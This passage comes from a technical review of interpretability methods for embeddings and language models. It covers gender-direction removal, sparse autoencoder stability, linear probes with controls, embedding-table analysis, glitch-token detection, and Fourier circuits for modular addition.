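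Grand and colleagues shuffled the words 10,000 times to estimate chance correlations, and 31 of the 52 combinations passed this test on both of their measures of agreement. To check whether a few obvious cases, such as a whale and a mouse, produced the correlations in those 31, they removed the ten most extreme items from each category. The median fell from 0.62 to 0.50, so most of the correlation remained. When they used only one end of each axis, the median dropped to 0.18 for the "large" end and to zero for the "small" end, so subtracting one end from the other matters.

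A successful projection shows that the vectors encode the order of the words on some scale, but not that the embedding has one direction for size. The nine differences used for an axis were only loosely aligned, with an average cosine of 0.53 between each one and the mean of the other eight, so another choice of opposites would give a somewhat different axis. Shuffling also can't rule out that the axis follows something that merely correlates with size in the text.

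### The dispute over the gender direction

If an axis measures a property, removing the axis might seem to remove the property. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried this with gender. They worked on word2vec vectors trained on Google News, in which the positions of occupations between "she" and "he" correlated at 0.51 with people's ratings of how stereotyped those occupations are. They took the differences within ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and used PCA to find the main direction g that the differences share. They then removed this direction from every word that is not gendered by definition:

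w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖.

A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word, including "babysit", was equally far from both.

Gonen and Goldberg tested how much gender information remained in the altered vectors. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by the original measure, leaving out words such as "mother", and had a clustering program split their vectors into two groups without labels. The groups matched the original gender associations with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the removal. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words, and it correctly classified 88.9% of 4,000 others, down from 98.3%. The classifier's accuracy was higher, at 96.5%, with a different method that trains GloVe to concentrate gender in one coordinate and then drops that coordinate.

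The removal formula explains most of this. In the Google News vectors, the average absolute cosine between occupations and g was 0.08. If two words lean the same way by that much, removing g lowers their inner product by only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, before the vectors are rescaled to length 1, so their neighbours hardly change. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist".

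Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender also affects similarities between neutral words, and called this indirect bias. For example, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity with "softball" to gender. But they calculated that share by comparing the similarity before and after removing the gender direction g, so their measure misses any gender information outside g.

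However, the classifier may have partly detected topics that correlate with gender. The extreme words include "teammates" and "rookie" on one side and "sew" and "diets" on the other, so a program that recognised sport and domestic life would do well. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that some similarities between words that lean towards the same gender are legitimate, such as the similarity between "mathematician" and "geometry". Whether the remaining pattern is harmful depends on its use. Gonen and Goldberg worry that a program for sorting job applications could learn to prefer men from such topical cues, without ever seeing the word "he".

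The geometric result is hard to dispute. A property that correlates with many others in the text leaves traces in many directions, so a projection of zero on one axis doesn't mean that the property is gone. Anyone who claims to have removed it should train a new classifier on the altered vectors and test it on held-out words.

### PCA and Fourier analysis of ordered words

For an ordered set such as the months, PCA shows the directions of greatest spread, and Fourier analysis measures how much of the spread follows waves of each frequency. If wₜ is the vector of the t-th of n words, with the average vector subtracted, the power at k cycles is

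P(k) = ‖Σₜ wₜ cos(2πkt/n)‖² + ‖Σₜ wₜ sin(2πkt/n)‖².

A high value of P(1) for the months means that their vectors vary in a yearly cycle. P(1) doesn't depend on which directions in the space this cycle lies along, so rotating the whole embedding leaves it unchanged.

Even meaningless data has a largest component and a highest peak, so both should be compared with a random baseline. Centred data for twelve months has eleven independent patterns: a sine and a cosine for each frequency from one to five cycles per year, and one pattern for six cycles. If the months are in random order, each pattern gets an equal share of the power on average, so the yearly wave gets 2/11, or 18%. Associations that fall off exponentially with σ = 1 would give it about 61%. The same kind of comparison works for PCA. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared their gender direction with ten random vectors in 300 dimensions,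 averaged over 1,000 draws. The random components shrank gradually, whereas the first gender component was far larger than the second.

A researcher who tries many pairs of components and shows the one with the best circle has to repeat the same search on the shuffled data. Otherwise the researcher is comparing the best of many plots of the real data with an average plot of the shuffled data.

Shuffling doesn't prevent researchers from reading too much into a real wave. The symmetry that Karkada and colleagues found in co-occurrence produces sine and cosine waves, and plotting any two of these against each other gives a looping figure called a Lissajous curve. A third component of the year embeddings can therefore rise and fall along the timeline without having any special historical meaning. Comparing the waves with those predicted from co-occurrence is better, because then only the differences,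 such as the kinks around the World Wars, need further explanation. A Fourier peak also doesn't guarantee a pattern that a model could use. A proof discussed under controlled training of number embeddings makes this precise.

### Independent components and sparse dictionaries

PCA keeps its directions perpendicular and ranks them by spread, so one component often blends several meanings. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead looks for directions along which the words' coordinates are as statistically independent as possible. Mixtures of independent quantities tend to look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves do. ICA therefore rescales the data to equal spread in every direction, then rotates them to move the coordinates' distributions as far from bell curves as it can. If the data follow a bell curve in every direction, no rotation is better than any other, but the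 program still returns components. Running it several times from different starting points shows which components recur.

Sparse coding represents each vector as a combination of a few directions, chosen from a set that can outnumber the space's dimensions. In 2018 Arora and colleagues applied it to words with several meanings. They argued that the vector for a word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, such as the item of clothing and the drawn match, and that sparse coding can recover those sense vectors.

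Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to the internal vectors of language models. For a vector h, the program computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c,

and training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and c to make ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of z at zero, which ReLU makes possible by zeroing negative values. Each column of D is a direction, and researchers call the direction together with its entry in z a feature. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency.

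If these features were the model's own units, training the autoencoder again should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They matched the features one to one to maximise the average cosine, and counted a feature as shared if both its row in E and its column in D had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the same partner. The two autoencoders shared 42% of about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% of 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B. Many unshared features had clear explanations, so a feature can have a sensible label and still not appear in another run. Older designs that penalise the sum of the activations were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features active.

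It is less clear what the instability means. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often and responded mainly to punctuation and fragments of words. Deleting them did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But taken together, the unstable features from one run covered much the same region of the space as those from another.

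For example, suppose one run finds the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). Both sets consist of perpendicular vectors of length 1 and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so none of them match by the usual threshold.

Curved shapes could be one source of this freedom. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) considers two ways an autoencoder could represent a circle or a curve. A small fixed group of features could span the plane or space that contains the whole shape, with all of them active at every point. Or each feature could cover its own stretch of the curve. On layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, five types of autoencoder did something in between. Reconstructing a shape took many more features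 than the number of dimensions it occupies, and the features were partly redundant. For the years, some features responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years.

Features can tile a curve in many equally good ways, so different runs may divide it differently. Someone who inspects the features one at a time could also miss the curve. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some shapes by grouping features by which ones switch on together or exclude each other. Grouping them by the cosine between their directions didn't work. They regard such regrouping as a workaround, because many features respond to several things at once.

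Other controls cast more doubt on the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues froze part of the autoencoder at random values, or let its directions move only slightly from random ones. The best of these restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of targeted edits to the model, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

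Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied autoencoders to transformers with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models, so the scores must partly reflect the input text.

These checks are needed even when reconstruction is good. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting how stable features are across random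 starts alongside the reconstruction loss.

### Linear probes

A probe starts from a property that the researcher already has in mind. For a numerical property y, such as the year of an event, it predicts

ŷ = u · v + b

from the vector v, with weights u and a constant b chosen to minimise the sum of (y − ŷ)² plus a penalty λ‖u‖² on large weights. If the probe predicts y well for words it has not seen, the vectors encode y in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

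Testing a probe on unseen words is essential because a linear probe given 60 words in 300 dimensions can generally fit any 60 numbers exactly, including random ones. This is why the year probes did badly on years they had not been trained on once they had 60 components.

A further problem with contextual vectors is that the same word can occur in both the training and test sentences. A probe for parts of speech could learn that "dog" is a noun and "run" usually a verb without finding any general code for nouns and verbs. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the vectors corresponds to these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus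 its accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 97% is weak evidence about how the vectors are organised. A simpler probe that gets 95% and 70% would be better evidence, because its selectivity is 25 points.

Random labels add little as a control for static embeddings if the test words are new, since a probe can't predict a random label for a word it hasn't seen. But the probe can do well by proximity alone if near-duplicates such as "banana" and "bananas" are split between the training and test sets, so related words should go into the same set. A claim about what a language model has learned should also be tested by running the same probe on a network with random weights.

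### Comparing tables of distances

Probes and dictionaries fit parameters to the data, and in high dimensions a fitted map can find structure that is not there. Representational similarity analysis involves no fitting. The researcher makes a table of the distances between every pair of items in one set of vectors, makes another for the same items in a second set, and measures how well the two tables agree. The method never compares a vector from one set directly with a vector from the other, so the sets can come from different models or from distant parts of the same model.

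Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, used it to test whether a language model arranges words for water, such as "ice", "cold water" and "steam", in the same way as temperatures in degrees Celsius. Their items are differences between two concepts, which they call moves. The move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. Within each set, the distance between two moves m and m′ is

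1 − cos(m, m′).

Eighteen water words gave 49 moves from colder to warmer, which form 1,176 pairs. Cowley and colleagues compared the two tables using Spearman's ρ, a correlation that uses only the rank order of the distances. At layer 10 of gemma-2-2b-it, the version of Gemma 2 2B trained to follow instructions, ρ was 0.62. They then shuffled the temperatures among the water words 5,000 times. Across these shuffles, ρ averaged 0.31 and was below about 0.41 in 95% of cases.

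The shuffled average isn't zero because many moves share a word. Suppose x, y and z are perpendicular vectors of length 1, representing three unrelated concepts. The moves from x to y and from x to z have an inner product of x · x = 1 and lengths of √2, so their cosine is 0.5. The moves from x to y and from y to z have a cosine of −0.5, because one ends where the other starts. Moves with no concept in common have a cosine of 0. About a fifth of the 1,176 pairs of moves share a word, and they produce the same pattern of high and low values in both tables even when the pairing is shuffled. When Cowley and colleagues compared the concepts themselves instead of the moves, the shuffled average was zero and the true pairing gave 0.33. The evidence in the main result is therefore the gap between 0.62 and 0.31.

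Corresponding moves pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07. The water words and the temperatures are more like two rough copies of the same figure, in planes at right angles to each other, than points along one common direction from cold to hot. A search for shared features in a sparse autoencoder would have missed the connection, because "boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 strongest features.

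Most of the concepts are phrases or numbers that span several tokens, so they have no row of their own in the embedding table. Cowley and colleagues instead gave each concept a steering vector, so the finding is about contextual vectors. To compute each steering vector, they collected responses to 72 prompts in two versions, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't, averaged the residual stream over each version, and subtracted the second average from the first. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to single sentences. Adding the vector to the residual stream should push the model's output towards the concept, which gives a way to check the vector.

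The researchers kept numerical temperatures out of the texts for the water words, and water words out of the texts for the temperatures, so the agreement can't come from sentences that mention both. They found it at all nine layers they tested, and also in two models with 32 billion parameters. The Celsius vectors were weak at steering, and at layer 10 only 40% of them reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, but dropping the weakest vectors did not change the conclusion. The same method found agreement between words for war and words for argument. It also found a match between food and ideas, but this disappeared at layer 10 when the researchers removed a single pair with a vector that didn't steer.

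The shuffles don't rule out the possibility that the two sets agree because both are ordered scales, since the theory of smooth co-occurrence predicts similar curves for many such scales. Water words might therefore agree almost as well with ages or years as with temperatures. Comparing the water words with an unrelated scale would show how much of the agreement is specific to temperature. Cowley and colleagues suspect that similar arrangements make it easy for the model to compare distant topics, but they leave open whether the model uses these arrangements.

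The table lists the claim that a positive result supports for each method, and the control it needs.

| Method | Claim supported | Control needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | The words share contexts | Random pairs matched for frequency; word groups chosen in advance, then shuffled |
| Analogy test | Pairs with the same relation differ by similar steps | Scores without the exclusion; nearest neighbour of the third word; reversed questions |
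| Projection onto an axis | The vectors encode the words' order on a scale | Shuffled words; extreme items left out; after removing the axis, a new classifier on held-out words |
| PCA and Fourier analysis | The vectors encode position in an ordered set | Shuffled order; random vectors; waves predicted from co-occurrence |
| ICA and sparse dictionaries | A few directions are enough to rebuild each vector | Several random starts; partly random autoencoders; a network with random weights |
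| Linear probe | A weighted sum can recover the property | Held-out words; random labels; a network with random weights |
| Comparison of distance tables | Two sets of vectors have a similar arrangement | Shuffled pairings that keep shared endpoints; an unrelated ordered set |

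## What the embedding tables of language models show

Anyone who has a language model's weights can read its input and output tables without running the model. How much these tables reveal about the computation depends on what the layers between them do.

### A model with no layers

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a transformer with no layers can at best approximate bigram statistics, which are how often each token directly follows another. It scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the current token's input vector and that possible next token's output vector.

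Take a language with three words, in which "cat" usually follows "the", "sleeps" usually follows "cat", and "the" usually follows "sleeps". The usual next word has a probability of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each. These vectors reproduce the probabilities:

| | Input vector | Output vector |
|---|---|---|
| the | (−0.59, 1.02) | (1.18, 0) |
| cat | (−0.59, −1.02) | (−0.59, 1.02) |
| sleeps | (1.18, 0) | (−0.59, −1.02) |

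After "the", the score for "cat" is 0.59² + 1.02² = 1.39, and the other two words each score −0.69. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The exponentials are 4, 0.5 and 0.5, so "cat" gets 4/5 = 0.8 and the others get 0.1 each.

Within each table, the vectors of the three words form an equilateral triangle. Only a comparison of the two tables shows which word follows which. The input vector of "the" matches the output vector of "cat" and is 120° away from the output vector of "the".

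With tied tables, this model could do no better than give every word a probability of one third. Each word would have a single vector, so the score for "cat" after "the" would equal the score for "the" after "cat", and the model couldn't represent word order. If we ignore order, the three pairs of different words are equally common, and the only pattern left is that words seldom repeat. The tied model can't represent that either, because on average the inner products of vectors with themselves are at least as large as those between different vectors.

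Layers remove this restriction, because they can change the vector between the lookup and the scoring. They also make the tables less informative. The final vector is the sum of the original embedding w and everything the layers have added, so the score for a token with output vector u is, leaving aside a final rescaling,

u · w + u · (output of layer 1) + u · (output of layer 2) + …

Only the first term comes from the tables alone. Elhage and colleagues call it the direct path and describe it as representing the bigram statistics that the other terms don't. It often seems to cover word pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Multiplying the two tables of a large model therefore doesn't recover its bigram statistics.

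Early in training, the link with bigrams is closer. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, analysed transformers with attention layers but no feedforward networks. Their models represent tokens as one-hot vectors, so the output matrix has an entry for every pair of tokens. If the weights start near zero, the entry for token j after token i initially grows in proportion to

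P(i) × [P(j | i) − 1/V],

where V is the size of the vocabulary. In the three-word language, this is 0.156 for "cat" after "the" and −0.078 for each of the other two words, which is the same 2 : −1 : −1 pattern as the scores above. The attention weights grow more slowly and combine bigrams with statistics about longer contexts.

### How the tables develop during training

In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) tracked the input and output embedding tables of two open models that keep them separate, using 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. At each checkpoint, they compared the distances between word vectors with human similarity ratings and grammatical categories.

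The agreement between Pythia's embeddings and the SimLex ratings came close to its final level within the first 10,000 of roughly 140,000 training steps. Agreement with parts of speech and verb classes peaked at about 15% of training and then settled somewhat lower. The results for OLMo were similar, except that agreement with parts of speech kept rising.

The finished tables reflect a narrower kind of similarity than GloVe does. Similarities between Pythia's input vectors correlated at 0.56 with ratings of pairs such as "car" and "truck", which are the same kind of thing, but at only 0.21 with ratings of pairs such as "car" and "road", which are related but different kinds of thing. The figures for GloVe were 0.59 and 0.50. A likely reason is that predicting the next token depends on which words can appear in the same position, while GloVe counts neighbours in a wider window.

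Word frequency affected the embedding tables throughout training. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency. The top 100 settled fastest, even though their vectors changed less per occurrence than those of rarer words. Only this group's final arrangement had no correlation with its random starting arrangement, so for less common words some of the geometry is left over from the random start. The theory of word2vec-like models assumes that training begins with vectors too small to affect the result, which is evidently not quite true of Pythia or OLMo.

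The vectors kept changing long after their agreement with linguistic categories had levelled off. Words with similar frequency ranks gradually moved closer together, and the pairs that converged most were rare technical nouns and their plurals, such as "qubit" and "qubits". Frequent words also tend to be grammatical words like "of", so the study could not separate the effect of frequency from that of grammatical role.

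The output table appears to change faster than the input table during training. Lopardo and colleagues found that after 20,000 steps of training the untied OLMo-1B, the average cosine between a token's current and starting vectors was 0.56 in the output table and 0.87 in the input table. In the tied version, the larger gradient from the output side may explain why the shared table resembles an output table. But when they multiplied the input side's gradient by five, the shared table's similarity to the untied input table rose only from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output table fell only from 0.384 to 0.369. With one training run per setting, such small changes are weak evidence that the gradient imbalance explains most of the bias toward the output table.

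He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the output table in more detail, using 32 checkpoints each of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. For each model, they fitted a single sparse dictionary to all the checkpoints to follow each feature through training. In Pythia, the features changed most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo-2, they changed most at 1% to 3%, but this peak wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance.

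They also trained linear probes to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories, such as animals, from the output vectors. In Pythia 160M, the median accuracy rose from chance (50%) to 87% by the end of training, and all 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000. Keeping variants such as "dog" and "Dog" in the same half of the data lowered the final median only to 84%. The early detection is compatible with Papadimitriou and Prince's peak at 15% of training, because a probe can succeed as soon as one direction separates a category, while a comparison of distances depends on all the directions.

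The more surprising result concerns what the model can express. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model with final vector h prefers "are" to "is" if

h · (u_are − u_is) > 0,

where u_are and u_is are the output vectors of the two words. In Pythia 6.9B at step 512, a probe on h could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, yet the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The information was in h, but not along the direction that separates the two output vectors.

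He and colleagues then combined Pythia 1B's final vectors from step 1,000 with the output table from the end of training, which raised accuracy on such sentences from 80% to 92.5%. Accuracy fell to 57% when they first rotated the later table to match the earlier one as closely as possible, so the gain depends on how the two tables are oriented. For more direct evidence, they trained three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of the output table. A faster rate made the table's features peak earlier and closed the gap between encoding and expression sooner, while the final losses were almost the same. They trained each model only once.

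A category that appears in the output table at a given training step may already have existed in the layers for some time. Similarly, a model that starts giving correct answers may only have learned to output information it already encoded.

### Finding under-trained tokens

The most established practical use of the tables is to find tokens that almost never occurred in the model's training text. Such tokens exist because a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, often gets its vocabulary from different text than the model trains on. When one of these "glitch tokens" appears in a prompt, the model may give a garbled or unrelated response. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", from GPT-2's vocabulary.

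Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, showed how to detect under-trained tokens from their vectors. If a model has separate input and output embedding tables, a token's input vector gets no gradient unless the token appears in the training text. Without a gradient, the vector either shrinks towards zero through weight decay or keeps its starting value, which is usually small. A short input vector therefore suggests that the token was under-trained.

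Each training step changes the output vectors of all tokens, even those absent from the text, because it pushes the vector of every token except the one that comes next away from the model's final vector. Unused tokens all receive similar updates, so their vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused and look for others that point the same way. They rely on this method when a model uses the same table for input and output.

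Vector length is harder to interpret in tied models, which use the same table for input and output. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the longest vectors in GPT-2's shared table belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens. This is the reverse of the pattern in a separate input table.

Land and Bartolo prompted each model to repeat its most suspicious 2% of tokens, and confirmed a token if the model never gave it a probability of even 1%. OLMo 7B's training text is public, and the indicators closely tracked how often each token occurred in it. Testing all 49,575 of the model's tokens confirmed 191, of which 175 were among the 993 most suspicious. Across models, the confirmed tokens usually made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Pythia 6.7B had only 14, probably because the model and its tokenizer were trained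 on the same data.

*MUTANT* (2025) applied the idea to tokenizer design. It added dummy tokens that never occurred in training and used their average vector to compare two tokenizers. The tokenizer that used the last tenth of its vocabulary for multi-word tokens produced far fewer under-trained tokens.

Behavioural tests flag many more tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this definition, 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 12% of Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of its vocabulary. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition, since a model can miscount the characters in a token it knows well.

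Tang and colleagues repair a glitch token by replacing it with other tokens that spell the same text, so the model looks up different rows of the embedding table. One model described a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", a single token, but correctly described an icon library when the name was split into "fort awesome". Across ten models, the repair fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average without changing any weights. This is good evidence that the layers could handle the text and that the original token was the problem, although splitting a token may also make the word easier to spell and its letters easier to count.

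Inferring a model's training data from its embedding tables is riskier. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* attempts this for OpenAI's open-weight model. A reader objected that the length of a token's vector depends on many factors besides how often the model saw the token in training, and that the argument assumes weight decay and separate input and output tables. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) searched the largest singular modes of the output table for over-represented vocabulary and found clusters of ethically concerning words in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Frequent patterns tend to produce large modes, but confirming that frequency explains these clusters would require word counts from the training text.

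### Projecting vectors onto the vocabulary

We can also use the output table to interpret vectors from elsewhere in the model. Vectors in the residual stream have as many dimensions as the output vectors, so we can score every token against any residual stream vector and list the highest-scoring tokens. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this method to the residual stream after an intermediate layer. It estimates what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

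*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) extended the method to weights. Each neuron in a feedforward network adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. In the three-word language, a neuron that adds (0, 1) would raise the score of "cat" by 1.02, lower that of "sleeps" by 1.02 and leave "the" unchanged, so we could label it a "cat" neuron. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives a real example, a neuron that promotes "press", "news" and "media".

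An attention head copies information between positions. Multiplying its matrix by an embedding table on each side gives a score for every pair of tokens. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) notes that if a model has separate input and output tables, the input table should go on the side the head reads from and the output table on the side it writes to.

Many neurons promote several unrelated groups of words, so a list of a neuron's top tokens is misleading. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for directions near a neuron's vector that give a few tokens extreme scores and most tokens scores near the average. A language model then describes each direction, and the researchers test whether text that fits the description activates the neuron more than neutral text does. In layer 18 of Llama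 3.1 8B, 71% of the descriptions passed, compared with 49% for the better of two methods based on sparse autoencoders and 25% for a random baseline. In layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B, 46% passed. Repeatedly taking and masking the top tokens did no better than chance. The researchers also had to exclude glitch tokens, because their extreme vector lengths skewed the search toward them.

These labels have some causal support. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed a single direction from a neuron's weights, the neuron stopped responding to the matching text but still responded to other text. This shows what activates the neuron, but not how much the model's answers depend on it.

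Projection assumes that a vector is already in the output table's format, but in early layers it often isn't. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in those layers the logit lens's top tokens are mostly outside the 1,000 most frequent. This is probably because most of the vocabulary is outside that group, so the top tokens may be little better than a random draw. The tuned lens is meant to correct the format with a linear map trained for each layer, but tying makes this correction harder. Lopardo and colleagues found that at the input of OLMo-1B, the tuned lens's predictions differed from the model's final ones by about 9.2 bits in the tied version and 7.0 in the untied one.

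A readable token may also be irrelevant to the answer. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top token.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reports vectors that change which task a model does but don't translate into meaningful words. For 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, Nadaf took the average residual-stream vector from prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average from prompts without them. Adding the difference to a new prompt often made the model do the task. Even when this worked more than 90% of the time, projecting the added vector onto the vocabulary gave an incoherent list of tokens. This is possible because a vector that determines which operation the layers perform need not resemble any particular answer.

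Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the same prompts without the added vector. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the correct answer rarely appeared among the lens's top ten tokens at any layer. A small nonlinear probe found the answer in five of these ten. The comparison is not quite even, because the steering test accepted the answer anywhere in several generated tokens, while the lens test checked only one position. But the incoherent lists still show that a vector can change behaviour reliably without a readable label.

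### How soon the layers rewrite the vectors

Even a language model's simplest predictions need its layers, which limits what the embedding tables can reveal about its computation. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) left the tables of trained Pythia and GPT-2 models untouched and searched for a small set of the other weights that, at their original values, could match bigram predictions with the rest set to zero. Bigram predictions use only the current token to predict the next. About 10 million weights were enough, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia 1B, keeping 0.17% of the weights outside the tables gave losses on individual tokens that correlated at 0.96 with those of a bigram model.

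The largest share of the bigram subnetworks' weights was in the first feedforward network. If the embedding tables still contained the full bigram statistics, as they do in a model with no layers, these subnetworks would need no layer weights. The first layer of the full models also sharply turned the vectors away from the current token's embedding and towards the prediction of the next token, both in GPT-2, which ties its tables, and in Pythia, which doesn't. Deleting the bigram subnetwork badly damaged the full model's predictions, so this early turn is important to the computation.

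If the months form a circle in the input embedding table, later layers could use it, because the original embedding remains part of the residual stream unless some layer cancels it out. But the first layer might also shift the vector for "January" towards tokens that often follow it, such as the numbers in dates, and later layers might use only this added information.

If two tokens had identical vectors in the input table, later layers could distinguish them only by context. Many under-trained tokens come close to this because their input vectors have shrunk to almost zero. The model's last step uses the output table to score each next token. Let u_are and u_is be the output vectors for "are" and "is". Moving the final vector along u_are − u_is raises the odds of "are" over "is", whatever the earlier layers have done.

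## Small networks trained on modular addition: one circle, more than one algorithm

Large language models have too many layers for anyone to trace a whole computation by hand, so researchers have trained much smaller networks on modular addition to see how a network might compute with a circle. Modular addition works like a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 5 = 3 because the count starts again after 12. In general, (a + b) mod n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n.

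The network receives each of the n numbers as a token with its own embedding, not as a quantity, and has to predict the token for the answer. Researchers know exactly what function the network has to compute, and there are only n² pairs of numbers to add, so they can test every one.

Co-occurrence statistics, which explained the months, can't explain a circle here. In the full list of sums, every first number appears once with every second number, and every input appears once with every answer. The PMI of every pair is therefore zero, apart from deviations caused by chance gaps in the training sample, so a word2vec-like model would have no pattern to learn. Only the combination of all three numbers has any structure, so if the trained embeddings form a circle, it comes from learning to add. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) predicts this circle from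 the symmetry of the task.

### The algorithm in a one-layer transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but learned to solve the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay that researchers call grokking.

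In a Fourier analysis, the embedding table had appreciable power at only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies. Each frequency k corresponds to a circle on which consecutive numbers are k/113 of a turn apart. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of the six circles (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and hardly used the other.

Nanda and colleagues inferred the following algorithm. For each of the five frequencies, write w = 2πk/113. The embedding table supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb, and the layer combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

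cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

The score for each candidate answer c is then a weighted sum of cos w(a + b − c) over the five frequencies. Each cosine equals 1, its maximum, when c is the right answer. One circle would barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones, because some wrong answer is always 1/113 of a turn away and scores 0.998. With equal weights, the five cosines add up to 5 for the right answer and to no more than 2.6 for any other.

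This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. To check that the network depended on these frequencies, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. They also found ten directions among the 512 neurons of the feedforward network, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and deleting them raised it to 5.27, above the 4.73 from random guessing.

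These tests are convincing evidence that the network gets its answers from the sine and cosine of w(a + b). They provide less evidence about how it computes those two values from a pair of points on a circle.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described two algorithms for modular addition. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the input. Others had constant attention, which weights every position equally, so the feedforward network receives little more than the sum of the two embeddings. Both kinds of network usually placed the numbers on circles.

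The Clock is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had inferred. Take 10 + 5 modulo 12, on a circle where each step is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 5 is at 150°, with coordinates (−0.866, 0.5). The Clock multiplies coordinates:

cosine of the sum: 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0

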